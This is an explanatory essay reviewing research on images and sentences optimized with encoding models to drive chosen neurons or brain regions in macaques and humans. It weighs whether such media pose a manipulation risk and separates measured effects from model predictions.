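# Can optimized media directly steer human neural states, and is this a manipulation risk?

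## How an image, sound or text can be optimized against a brain

Optimized media are images, sounds, videos and texts that someone has adjusted, usually over many rounds of trial and measurement, to produce a chosen effect on an audience. Most of this adjustment is guided by behaviour, as when a platform keeps the thumbnail that drew more clicks. Neuroscientists have developed a version guided by brain activity, in which they choose a neural state, meaning a pattern of activity across a set of neurons or brain regions at a given moment, and compute a picture or clip that should produce it. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used computed images to push neurons in monkeys past their natural levels of activity. Such results raise the question of whether media could steer people's perception, mood or decisions in ways they cannot notice.

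All media already steer neural states in a weak sense. Any picture, for example, quickly changes the state of the viewer's brain. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) traces the route in primates. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This chain of cortical areas, called the ventral stream, supports object recognition. Each area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and roughly 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, much of IT shows activity specific to that image. The response is close to a reflex and appears even in animals that have no task to perform.

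Even a road sign alters neural activity, so such a change is not in itself evidence of danger. The danger depends on how precise the change is (a few neurons, one region, or the visual system at large), how strong it is compared with the effect of ordinary pictures, how long it lasts after the stimulus ends, and whether the viewer can tell that someone has tampered with the picture.

V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles and many V4 neurons to curved boundaries, but it is harder to describe what IT neurons respond to. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that might fire strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Such a combination is hard to guess, so researchers turned to automatic search to target neurons more precisely.

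### The procedure

A full experiment involves recording responses, fitting a model, choosing a target, searching for a stimulus and testing it on the brain. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, did all of this in two days. On the first day they showed a macaque at least 10,000 photographs, twice each, while electrodes recorded from about ten sites in IT. Overnight they fitted an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response from the stimulus. They then chose a target, such as more activity at one site and no change at the others, and a computer searched for small changes to new photographs that the model predicted would produce it. On the second day the monkey saw the original and altered photographs in random order, typically 40 times each, and the researchers compared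 the responses.

Most of the encoding model comes from an existing artificial neural network, because brain data are scarce. Gaziv and colleagues took a network already trained to classify photographs and learned, for each recording site, which weighted mix of the network's internal features best matched the site's activity. Their network was robustified, meaning that its training included adversarial perturbations (small changes computed to upset its output) so that it would resist them. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) calls it infeasible to train a deep network from scratch on the amount of human brain-scan data that anyone can reasonably collect. It instead fits a simple regression from a pretrained network's features to each voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures as one unit.

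Text works the same way, with a language model supplying the features. *A synchronized multimodal neuroimaging dataset for studying brain language processing* took word representations from a middle layer of the language model BERT, adjusted their timing to match the slow response of blood flow, and fitted a regression to each voxel. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the match to the brain gets closer as models grow. Encoding models also exist for sound and video.

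With a model in hand, the search has a compact statement:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; S(f(x))$$

Here $x$ is a candidate stimulus, $f(x)$ is the predicted or measured response to it, and $S$ is a score for how well that response meets the goal. The stimulus $x^*$ is the one with the highest score among those allowed. The allowed set might be every image a generator can produce, or every version of a photograph within a pixel budget, which is a cap on the length (ℓ2 norm) of the vector of pixel changes.

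Experiments differ mainly in what they put into $S$. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) uses two-second videos as candidates and scores each by the average predicted response across the voxels of one brain region. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores images by how closely the scalp recording they evoke resembles a target recording. If the share of viewers who click replaces $f(x)$, the same formula describes ordinary headline testing.

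The last step, testing the optimized stimuli on the brain, is the most tempting to skip. A search for the highest predicted score tends to find stimuli whose effects the model overestimates. Gaziv and colleagues saw this in their monkeys, where the effects were weaker and less selective than the model predicted. They also ran a simulation in which a known network stood in for the animal. Even when they fitted the model to a very large set of images, the ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times lower than predicted. Tang and colleagues have so far tested their videos only on the model, so their results are predictions about brains.

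### Following a gradient, or trial and error

When $f$ is an artificial network, the computer can calculate a gradient, which tells it how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score and calculates the gradient again.

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta \, \nabla_x S(f(x_k))$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, and Gaziv and colleagues typically took 5,000 steps over images of about 150,000 numbers each. These steps don't require any time with the animal.

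*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) explains that a gradient can't be calculated for a living brain, because that requires knowing every connection and its strength. The paper's alternative has three parts: an image generator that turns a string of numbers into a picture, a neuron whose response serves as the score, and a genetic algorithm. The algorithm shows a batch of pictures, keeps the number strings behind the best ones, recombines and slightly alters them, and shows the next batch. This is a closed loop, since each measured response helps to choose the next stimulus. In one trial that used a unit of an artificial network instead of a neuron, 500 batches of 20 images produced a picture that scored 72, while the best of 1.4 million photographs scored 41.

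Wang and Ponce ran such loops on real neurons, showing each image for 100 milliseconds with a gap of 150. At that pace, 10,000 images would take about 42 minutes of unbroken viewing. The choice of generator mattered greatly in V1, where the search significantly raised activity in all ten runs with a generator of texture-like pictures but in none with one that makes realistic objects. In posterior IT, the two generators did about equally well, with 67 and 65 successes out of 106.

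In practice, researchers mix these methods. Tang and colleagues had a model with a gradient available but used an evolutionary search, because the gradient-based method they tried produced videos with lower predicted responses than ordinary clips. Li and colleagues treat the brain as a black box, fit an approximate statistical model to the scores collected so far, and follow that model's gradient. Text optimization tends towards trial and error for a different reason. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so a program has to propose whole substitutions and score them.

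### A toy example with two neurons

Suppose a photograph makes neuron A fire 20 times a second and neuron B 30 times. An editor has two controls, $a$ for the curvature of the outlines and $b$ for redness, and either can go up or down. All the numbers are invented:

$$A = 20 + 6a + 2b \qquad\qquad B = 30 + 3a + 4b$$

The pixel budget caps the total edit, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, at 5. The goal is to raise A and leave B alone.

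| Goal | Curvature $a$ | Redness $b$ | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Raise A, ignore B | 4.7 | 1.6 | 52 | 51 |
| Raise A, hold B still | 4 | −3 | 38 | 30 |
| Raise A, let B drift by 2 | 4.2 | −2.7 | 40 | 32 |

Following A's gradient alone more than doubles A's firing, but also raises B's by about two thirds as much. To hold B still, the editor adds curvature and removes redness in the proportion that makes their effects on B cancel ($3 \times 4 - 4 \times 3 = 0$). A then gains only 18 instead of 32. Letting B change slightly recovers some of the lost gain.

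An experimenter who could not see the equations would have to test edits, scoring each one as A's gain minus twice any change in B. The edits (3, −3) and (4, −1) each score 6, but their average, (3.5, −2), scores 12 out of a possible 18. Combining the edits works here because each was partly right.

Real neurons differ from those in the toy example. Some respond so similarly that no edit fully separates them. When Gaziv and colleagues required zero predicted side effects, their search found no usable edit, so they allowed small ones. The slopes also change from picture to picture, so each photograph needed its own edit.

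### What the recordings can and cannot measure

Implanted electrodes come closest to the neurons. According to *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012), a fine electrode can isolate single cells next to its tip, or pick up the pooled firing of a small population within 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres. Timing is accurate to the millisecond, but electrodes require surgery and sample very few neurons. Gaziv and colleagues controlled about ten sites in an area of roughly 10 million neurons, and it is unknown what the other neurons were doing.

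Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires no surgery and covers the whole brain. It tracks blood oxygen, which changes seconds after the neurons do, and can locate the change to within a millimetre or so. But each voxel holds many neurons, and Logothetis warns that the signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. In some recordings, the blood response was just as strong even though the neurons had stopped firing. Researchers dispute how often the signal is misleading. TUM's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025) reports that a raised signal accompanied reduced activity in around 40 per cent of cases. However, the study's estimates of oxygen use vary so much between participants that the direction of the change is uncertain for most voxels. When a synthesized image "drives" a region in a scanner, we can safely conclude only that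 it changed the region's blood oxygen, probably by increasing activity there.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at the scalp. It is cheap, wearable and fast enough to track neural activity, but the skull blurs the signal. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* puts the raw spatial resolution at 5 to 9 centimetres. EEG also barely detects activity in deep structures. *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models* estimates that signals from the amygdala, which is central to fear and rapid threat detection, weaken at least a hundredfold before reaching the scalp. Someone optimizing images with EEG alone could not check whether the images had affected the amygdala.

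### Four outcomes to keep apart

These methods most directly measure changes in neural response, and often measure nothing else. Gaziv and colleagues counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appeared. Their result is strong evidence about neural activity in that tenth of a second, but it does not show what the animal saw or whether any effect lasted.

Finding out whether an image changes perception requires a separate test in which the subject reports what it sees. The edits in that experiment were nearly invisible to humans even when they pushed neurons beyond their normal range, and the researchers suggest that many different states of IT may accompany the same percept. Yet activity in IT can alter perception. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) passed current through electrodes in the IT cortex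 of two monkeys that were matching pictures, and the animals' answers shifted. The shifts correlated with the model's predictions at 0.53. But this experiment used electrical current, and an image that produced the same activity might not have the same effect.

Optimizing an image for a target does not by itself show that the image changed what someone felt or paid attention to. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images synthesized to maximize a model's prediction of amygdala activity. A high prediction does not establish that the amygdala responded that way, or that anyone felt afraid. Li and colleagues did study emotion in people, but in that task they optimized the images using participants' own ratings rather than EEG signals.

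Most people who worry about manipulation are worried about changed beliefs or choices, though manipulation involves further conditions. The monkeys' choices are not evidence of such a change, because by picking the matching picture they reported what they perceived. To show that a stimulus changed what someone thinks or buys, researchers must measure opinions or decisions and include a comparison group that saw something else. Changing beliefs also doesn't require a neural target, since a persuasive article can do it without its writer ever measuring brain activity.

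## Images that control neurons in monkeys

The most precise evidence that a picture can put a brain into a chosen state comes from macaque monkeys, because electrodes in their visual cortex record the firing that each picture causes. In the earliest experiments, researchers looked for whatever picture made a neuron respond most strongly, however strange it looked. Later they looked for small edits to ordinary photographs that changed the responses of some neurons but not others. Steering viewers without their noticing would also require small edits, because people would notice a screen full of meaningless texture.

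### Images that beat natural pictures

On 2 May 2019, two teams published images that activated neurons in macaques more strongly than natural pictures did. Bashivan and colleagues targeted area V4, midway along the ventral stream. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they showed the same pictures to the animals and to an artificial network trained to recognise objects, then matched each recorded neuron to a node of the network. The team mapped 5 to 40 of V4's millions of neurons at a time.

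To "stretch" a neuron, the team computed an image meant to raise its activity far above the level natural images usually cause. The stretched neurons were on average about 40 per cent more active than they were for natural images like those in the network's training set. A "one-hot" image is meant to activate one neuron as much as possible while keeping its neighbours' activity very low. This is harder because nearby V4 neurons often respond to the same patch of the visual field, so an image that excites one tends to excite the others. For most of the neurons they tried, the researchers still raised the target neuron's activity with little increase in the others.

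The resulting images don't resemble natural objects. The McGovern Institute's *Algorithms of intelligence* (2019) describes a one-hot image as a random-looking group of pixels. Because synthetic images are so unlike the photographs that the network learned from, its predictions were about 54 per cent accurate for them, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural images. The network could find images that worked, but it was poor at predicting exactly how strongly a neuron would respond.

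Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did not use a model of the neuron. They tested IT neurons in six monkeys with the genetic search that Xiao and Kreiman describe. Each run began with 40 random grey textures. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second. The computer then kept the ten images that had caused the most firing and bred 30 new ones. A run could last 250 rounds, or one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would hold its gaze still.

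One neuron's firing rose by about 50 spikes per second over a run of the search. Repeat searches on other days again produced a brown object topped by a small pink or brown patch with dark spots. The researchers later showed this neuron 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten most effective were of a monkey's head and torso.

Across all the animals, firing rose significantly in 45 of 46 runs. Each run also included ordinary pictures of faces, body parts and places, and responses to these stayed stable or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable. The best evolved image drew a significantly stronger response than the best natural one in only 24 runs, and a significantly weaker response in one. At one site, photographs of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown drew slightly stronger responses than any image the search produced.

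Walker and Sinz led related work in mice, reported in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in V1 of each of five mice while the animals viewed 5,000 natural images. They then fitted a network to the recordings and used it to compute, for each of 150 neurons per mouse, the image that should excite it most. All the test images had the same average brightness and contrast, so a synthetic image could not excite a neuron more just by being brighter or having higher contrast.

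In one mouse, the team also searched 5,000 new natural images for the best one for each neuron and cropped it to match the synthetic image. Of 150 neurons, 114 responded more strongly to the synthetic image, but the difference was statistically significant in only 52, and 11 responded significantly more to the natural crop. The two images often looked very similar. At least in mouse V1, the synthetic images seem to be purer versions of features that are common in nature.

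Whether an image exceeds the "natural range" therefore depends on which natural images the researchers tried, and a few thousand is a small sample of what an animal might see. A neuron also has no single best image. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once for the same IT site, each with a different image generator. One produced a brown curved surface and the other a bird-like creature on grass. The two images caused about the same amount of firing and contained a similar curved edge. Software built to detect one of these images would miss the other.

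### Edits too small to see

In these experiments, the researchers could change the picture as much as they liked. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured how much a neuron's response can change when the picture hardly does. They defined a site's sensitivity to a photograph $x$ as the largest change in its response $r$ that any edit $\delta$ within the pixel budget $\epsilon$ can cause:

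$$s(x,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left|\,r(x)-r(x+\delta)\,\right|$$

The measured sensitivity is a lower limit, because nobody can try every possible edit on a living animal. The team tested budgets from 1 to 10. Turning a single pixel from black to white uses 1.73, because each of its three colour values changes by 1 and $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a photograph, a budget of 10 changes each value by about 2.6 per cent of its full range, and a budget of 1 by about 0.26 per cent.

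Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 IT sites in a monkey over six days. After each session they refitted their model using responses to both the original and edited pictures, then computed new edits for the next day. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest edits grew 2.7-fold. Random noise had much less effect, which helps explain why earlier researchers, who had no model to guide them, underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

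All 21 sites were sensitive. Units in a standard artificial network were about ten times more sensitive than the monkey's neurons, while units in robustified networks were slightly less sensitive. In another test, the team took pictures from the category that excited a site least (dogs, for one site) and edited them to raise its firing. A budget of about 4, on average, was enough for the edited pictures to cause as much firing as pictures from the category that normally excited the site most. With a budget of 10, they caused 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for that category, and they usually still did not look like they belonged to it.

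Guo and colleagues tested whether people could see the edits by flashing pairs of images to 50 online participants, for a tenth of a second each, and asking whether the two were identical. At a budget of 1, participants were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were right 97 per cent of the time when the two images were plainly different, so they were paying attention. But the test covered only the smallest edits and very brief glimpses. The edits that turned dogs into super-stimuli were ten times larger, and someone with longer to look might notice them.

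Neurons at the top of the ventral stream react to changes that people can't see, which is puzzling because a slightly altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be more fragile than it seems. Alternatively, the brain may correct the errors, either by combining many IT neurons or in a later area, in which case a large effect at one site may barely change what the animal perceives. In 2023, members of the same MIT group reported that edits designed with a robustified network can strongly change what people see, so recognition is vulnerable to at least some edits.

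### Changing some neurons and sparing others

Guo and colleagues designed each edit for one site and ignored its effect on the others. Gaziv and colleagues instead tried to produce a chosen pattern across a small population. They wanted neighbouring neurons to keep responding as they would to the unedited photograph. This differs from the one-hot goal, because a perfect one-hot image would silence a neuron's neighbours and so remove much of the brain's normal response to the scene.

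They ran six experiments in three macaques and tested about 60 goals. Each goal was a direction $\hat{u}$, meaning a list of which sites should rise and in what proportion. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the sites' responses when an edited photograph replaces the original. The part of $\Delta$ that lies along $\hat{u}$ is the intended effect, and the remainder, $\Delta_\perp$, is the side effect. For each photograph, the computer searched for the edit that minimized

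$$\mathcal{L}=\left(1-\frac{\Delta\cdot\hat{u}}{t}\right)^{2}+\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}-b\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of sites. The first term shrinks as the intended effect approaches $t$. The researchers set $t$ at 1,000, far out of reach, so a stronger effect always improves the score. The second term is zero while the side effect stays within an allowance $b$. Above that it rises very steeply, because $\lambda$ is a million. In the earlier toy example with two neurons, the edit that let neuron B drift by 2 followed the same kind of rule.

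The unit of measurement is σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images. A site's normal responses span about 4σ from weakest to strongest. Gaziv and colleagues set the allowance for side effects between 0.1σ and 0.5σ. They also adjusted the responses mathematically to account for sites whose responses normally rise and fall together.

The simplest goal was to raise one site and leave the rest alone. In an experiment with seven sites, the team made three edited versions of each of 50 photographs, with a different target site for each version:

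| Target site | Range for original photographs (spikes per second) | Average for edited photographs (spikes per second) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

These rates are high partly because each site pools the spikes of several neurons. At sites 1 and 2, the average edited photograph caused more firing than the best original. At site 3, firing stayed within its normal range, but the average edited photograph caused nearly as much as the best original. Firing at the other sites in the group typically changed very little.

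Effects were weaker when a goal involved several sites at once. In four experiments, each with ten sites and ten goals, responses moved an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction, about two thirds of a site's normal range. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the side effect.

That ratio makes the control look cleaner than it was, because the formula averages the side effect over the nine directions other than the target. A 2.7σ shift at 2.6 to 1 implies an average drift of about 1.04σ across those nine. For any one photograph, these drifts combine to move the population about 3.1σ off target ($1.04 \times \sqrt{9}$), slightly farther than the 2.7σ it moved in the target direction.

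Averaging over several photographs improved the ratio to 4.9 to 1, because the intended effect was the same for each photograph while the side effects varied and partly cancelled out. The same averaging could make an edited video more precise than an edited photograph, but only if later brain areas add up activity over a second or two, which the experiment did not test.

The averages also overrepresent easy goals. Gaziv and colleagues used their model to rank 637 goals by difficulty, and in three of the four experiments they tested the eight ranked easiest and the two ranked hardest. The monkeys' responses largely confirmed the ranking, so an arbitrarily chosen goal would often be harder to achieve than the averages suggest.

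### Imitating natural viewing

Laboratory images usually appear in random order with blank screens between them, whereas people looking at an everyday scene move their eyes to a new spot several times a second. To imitate this, Gaziv and colleagues took twelve smartphone photographs and cut eight crops from each, at places where the eyes might land. The monkey kept its eyes still while the crops appeared in sequence, each for 180 milliseconds with a 20-millisecond gap. The edits worked about as well as in the usual laboratory format, with a typical shift of 2.9σ compared with 3.2σ.

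The researchers chose the letters "MIT" as the target for this test to show that the pattern could be arbitrary. They drew the letters on a grid with six rows and eleven columns. Each row stood for one dimension of the recorded population's activity, and each column was a separate goal with its own set of edited crops. The letters were clearly recognisable when the researchers plotted the measured changes side by side.

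However, the letters never appeared in the monkey's brain all at once. The picture is a chart of eleven separate results, each averaged over 96 crops and 25 repeats per crop. The team would have needed 91 sites to produce the whole pattern at once.

The test also avoided a difficulty of natural viewing, because the researchers chose the crops beforehand and could compute every edit in advance. If the viewer were free to look anywhere, a computer would have to capture or predict each view and edit it within the fifth of a second before the eyes moved on. That leaves little time for a search of thousands of steps.

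### Why control falls short

A single overlay that worked on every scene, like a tinted lens, would avoid this computation. Gaziv and colleagues used their model to search for such an overlay, but the model predicted that it would have no net effect. They attribute this to the very non-linear relation between pixels and IT activity, which is also why each photograph needed its own edit. The model predicted that seven standard Photoshop effects would also do little in the intended direction and would cause larger side effects.

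The team did not test these predictions on the monkeys. If they are right, nobody could steer a chosen set of IT neurons by applying one filter to everything on a screen. A film-maker or advertiser could still edit each frame in advance, but would not know where each viewer will look.

Even the edits that worked fell short of the model's predictions, and Gaziv and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Each animal's visual system may have quirks that no general model captures, the network may be a flawed model of IT, or there may have been too little recording data to match the network's features to the sites accurately. Poor matching alone can greatly weaken control. In their simulation, a copy of the network stood in for the animal, so the model was correct by construction, yet control still fell well short.

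A model that predicts neural responses well can still be poor at controlling them. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard network with a robustified one that predicted IT responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers used each network to make 11 versions of a photograph that should move a site's firing in even steps, from below its normal response to above it. The correlation between intended and measured responses was 0.86 for the robustified network and 0.47 for the standard one in one monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in a second. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reports the same advantage for robustified networks in a larger comparison of ten networks, with recordings from five macaques.

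Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain the gap with a simple linear model. Natural images vary a lot in some features and hardly at all in others, such as very fine texture. When researchers fit a model to natural images, a feature that hardly varies has little effect on the predictions, so its weight can be badly wrong without hurting the fit much. A search for the image with the strongest predicted response then exploits that wrong weight.

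Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's true response is 3 × shape. Among natural photographs, shape varies by about 1 and fine texture by only 0.01. A model that predicts 3 × shape + 20 × texture is wrong by only about 0.2 on these photographs, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the error. An edit of size 1 that follows the model's weights changes texture by 0.99 and shape by only 0.15. The model predicts that the response will rise by 20, but it rises by 0.4. An edit of the same size to shape alone would have raised it by 3.

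Prince and colleagues similarly found that the robustified network's edits emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's edits relied more on local textures such as hair and fur. So a company's evidence that its model accurately predicts brain responses to ordinary pictures is only weak evidence that the model could control those responses.

Lowering a neuron's activity seems harder than raising it. One obstacle is that a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. Gaziv and colleagues tested only increases in their monkeys, after preliminary work suggested that decreases would be weaker. Their published comparison of the two is again a model prediction, based on ten photographs and seven sites.

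In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) recorded V1 and V4 neurons in three macaques and found that many fire steadily even when the screen is blank. For these neurons, the natural images that the model ranked lowest pushed firing below the resting level. For neurons that are nearly silent at rest, the model could not reliably pick out such images, because there was hardly any activity to suppress. Franke and colleagues also synthesized images that should suppress firing, but they tested these only on other models. Prince and colleagues showed monkeys graded images that included some meant to reduce firing. The high correlation for the robustified network suggests that some downward control is possible, but it doesn't show how strong that control was.

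*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a different way to find images that excite or suppress neurons. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to describe what the most effective pictures for a neuron had in common, and did the same for the least effective ones. They then generated new images from the descriptions. They predict that the images meant to excite would push more than 96 per cent of V1 and V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. The images meant to suppress would push 97.6 per cent of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56 per cent of V1 neurons. If recordings confirm this, a one-sentence description and an image generator may be enough to excite many of these neurons without a search over pixels, though someone would still have to record the neurons first and fit a model to them.

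The number of neurons is a more basic limit. Activity across IT's millions of neurons probably varies in at least 1,000 independent ways, but Gaziv and colleagues' formula penalizes side effects only at the ten or so sites with electrodes. An edit could disturb thousands of other neurons without affecting the score. Each additional site whose activity must stay constant also rules out some edits, and it is unknown how many would remain with thousands of such sites. The researchers say that their results apply most safely to small populations of neurons.

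### From IT to mood and behaviour

Both MIT teams have proposed uses that go beyond what they measured. IT sends signals to the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. In 2019, Bashivan suggested that images might one day help treat mood disorders such as depression, if researchers had a good model of the neurons involved. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that edits to what a person sees could change activity in the amygdala or the prefrontal cortex while barely disturbing normal perception, though they describe the idea as speculative. They imagine delivering the edits through augmented reality glasses, which would alter the wearer's view in real time, or through any ordinary screen.

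The idea depends on how those later areas respond to IT activity. Gaziv and colleagues hope that IT states which accompany the same percept can affect the amygdala differently, but the amygdala might not respond to those differences. The team recorded only in IT, so settling this would require recordings from the amygdala. The monkeys earned water for looking at a white dot, a task that could not have revealed a change in what they felt or wanted.

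Glasses for people would also need a model of the wearer's brain. Gaziv and colleagues fitted their model to electrode recordings from the same animal whose activity they then tried to control. Healthy people don't have electrodes in their brains, so the designer would have to use coarser, non-invasive recordings or a model fitted to other brains. If the researchers are right that each visual system has its own quirks, edits designed for one brain may work less well on another.

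## Images and sentences that drive chosen regions of the human brain

Researchers who try to drive activity in healthy people's brains mostly measure it with fMRI and usually target a whole region. A common target is the fusiform face area (FFA), a part of the ventral stream that responds more to faces than to other things. Researchers locate such regions in each person's brain with a short scan, during which the person views pictures of faces, bodies, words and places.

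A region is a much coarser target than Gaziv and colleagues' ten recording sites, but regions such as the face area exist in nearly everyone, so researchers can fit an encoding model to some people's brains and test it on others. Most of the image experiments use models built from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight volunteers each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions.

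### Ways to make the images

A group at Cornell introduced NeuroGen in 2022. It connects an NSD encoding model to an image generator called BigGAN-deep, which takes a category, such as a breed of dog, and a string of random numbers that sets the details. NeuroGen adjusts the numbers over many rounds to raise the response that the encoding model predicts. In *Modulating human brain responses via optimal natural image selection*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to record how people's brain regions responded to images designed this way.

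*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* does without a generator. The search starts from a plain grey image and changes the image itself over 2,500 steps, guided by a model of responses to two hours of film clips. A picture that excites the whole visual system would score well for any region, so the researchers subtract what their five target regions have in common:

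$$\text{score}(x) = (\beta_{\text{target}} - \bar{\beta}) \cdot \varphi(x)$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features that an artificial network finds in image $x$, $\beta_{\text{target}}$ is the set of weights that turns those features into a predicted response, and $\bar{\beta}$ is the average of these weights over the five regions. The images for the FFA contain recognizable parts of faces.

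More recent methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. In BrainDiVE, the gradient of an encoding model steers those steps. García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), in *BrainACTIV*, edit an existing photograph instead. They describe the photograph by a list of numbers $z$, which they take from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. They then predict a region's response from the direction of $z$:

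$$\hat{y} = w \cdot \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} + b$$

Because this model is linear, its weights $w$ point in the direction that raises the prediction most, and $-w$ points in the direction that lowers it most, so no long search is needed. The program rotates $z$ part of the way towards $w$, and a diffusion model redraws the photograph from the rotated $z$. One setting controls how far to rotate, and another controls how much of the original layout to give up. Unlike the nearly invisible edits in the monkey experiments, these edits change what the picture shows. Edits for the FFA add faces, and edits for the visual word form area, which responds to writing, add text.

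*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) also searches among compact descriptions of images, and a diffusion model draws the result. A second encoding model, not used in the search, then predicts whether the finished picture will still have the intended effect. When the researchers asked for a strong response in the FFA and a weak one in a region that responds most to places, they got faces on plain backgrounds; asking for strong responses in both produced faces among buildings. The brain responses in both cases are model predictions.

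### Measured and predicted effects

Of these five methods, only BrainACTIV has no reported test in new scans. The evidence for BrainDiVE is a conference abstract, *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex* (Henderson, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

| Source | Target | People newly scanned | Comparison | Outcome |
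|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues (NeuroGen) | Face, body and word areas | 6 | Images with an average predicted response | Measured: significantly higher in all three |
| *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* | Five visual regions | 2 in one test, 4 in another | Images made for the other regions | Measured: significantly higher in three regions for one person and one for the other; in three regions for the group of four |
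| Henderson and colleagues (BrainDiVE) | Several visual regions | Not stated | Not stated | Measured: "robust and specific" responses |
| García Cerdas and colleagues (BrainACTIV) | Six visual regions | None | The unedited photograph | Predicted only: rises and falls as intended |
| Chen and colleagues (NeuroVolve) | Six visual regions | None | The best natural photographs | Predicted only: higher for most people and regions |
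| Chen and colleagues (NeuroVolve) | Amygdala | 6 | Photographs with a predicted response near zero | Measured: significantly higher |

The papers mostly report whether a rise in brain activity was statistically significant, not its percentage size. The choice of comparison therefore matters a lot, because an image can easily produce a stronger response than an average picture but no stronger than a well-chosen photograph.

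Gu and colleagues tested this by showing people the NeuroGen images alongside the 40 photographs, out of 72,000 in NSD, with the highest predicted response for each region. In the face and body areas, the two sets did about equally well. In the word area, the photographs did significantly better, probably because they included road signs that people could read. BigGAN-deep generated objects that usually carry text, such as bottles and speedometers, but the text was illegible.

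In the amygdala experiment, Chen and colleagues started from 65 photographs expected to leave the amygdala near its average level, and evolved each into one version meant to raise its activity and another meant to lower it. The "high" versions did raise it, but here too, ordinary photographs did about as well. The 65 selected for their high predicted response raised activity by an amount that was not significantly different. The evidence for lowering activity is weaker. The evolved "low" images did not differ significantly from the neutral photographs, although the selected "low" photographs did. Because the researchers averaged the six participants together before testing for differences between images, their statistics support the claim that other images of the same kind would work, but provide little evidence of how consistently the effect would appear in other people.

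For these targets, synthetic images have not yet beaten the best photographs selected from a large library, whereas in monkeys they often beat natural images. This may be partly because 72,000 photographs are much harder to beat than the few thousand that the animal researchers used. Gu and colleagues also set their generator to favour realistic pictures over varied ones. They point to timing as well, since experimenters using electrodes can improve an image while the animal is watching, whereas Gu and colleagues had to finish all their images before the scan.

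Researchers can improve a stimulus during the scan if it is simple. In *Towards generative AI based fMRI paradigms*, Gallitto (2025) had an algorithm adjust a checkerboard while each of ten people lay in the scanner. The algorithm settled within 35 trials, generally on maximum contrast and a frequency of about 18 hertz, though the best frequency varied widely between people. A realistic picture has vastly more settings to adjust than a checkerboard, which has only a few.

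### From one brain to another

Several of these effects carried over to people whose data had not been used to make the images. Gu et al. and Chen et al. each built images from the eight NSD volunteers' data, then scanned six new people. In the second test in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, images based on four people's data drove the intended regions in four others. This transfer is plausible because different people's face areas all respond more strongly to faces, even if no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in another.

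Brain responses to individual pictures are much less consistent across people. Gu and colleagues compared how strongly the face, body or word areas of two participants responded to the same set of images, and found correlations from 0 to 0.35. In most cases, the correlation was higher between one person's responses to two viewings of the images. A model of the individual viewer might therefore work better than a model of the group.

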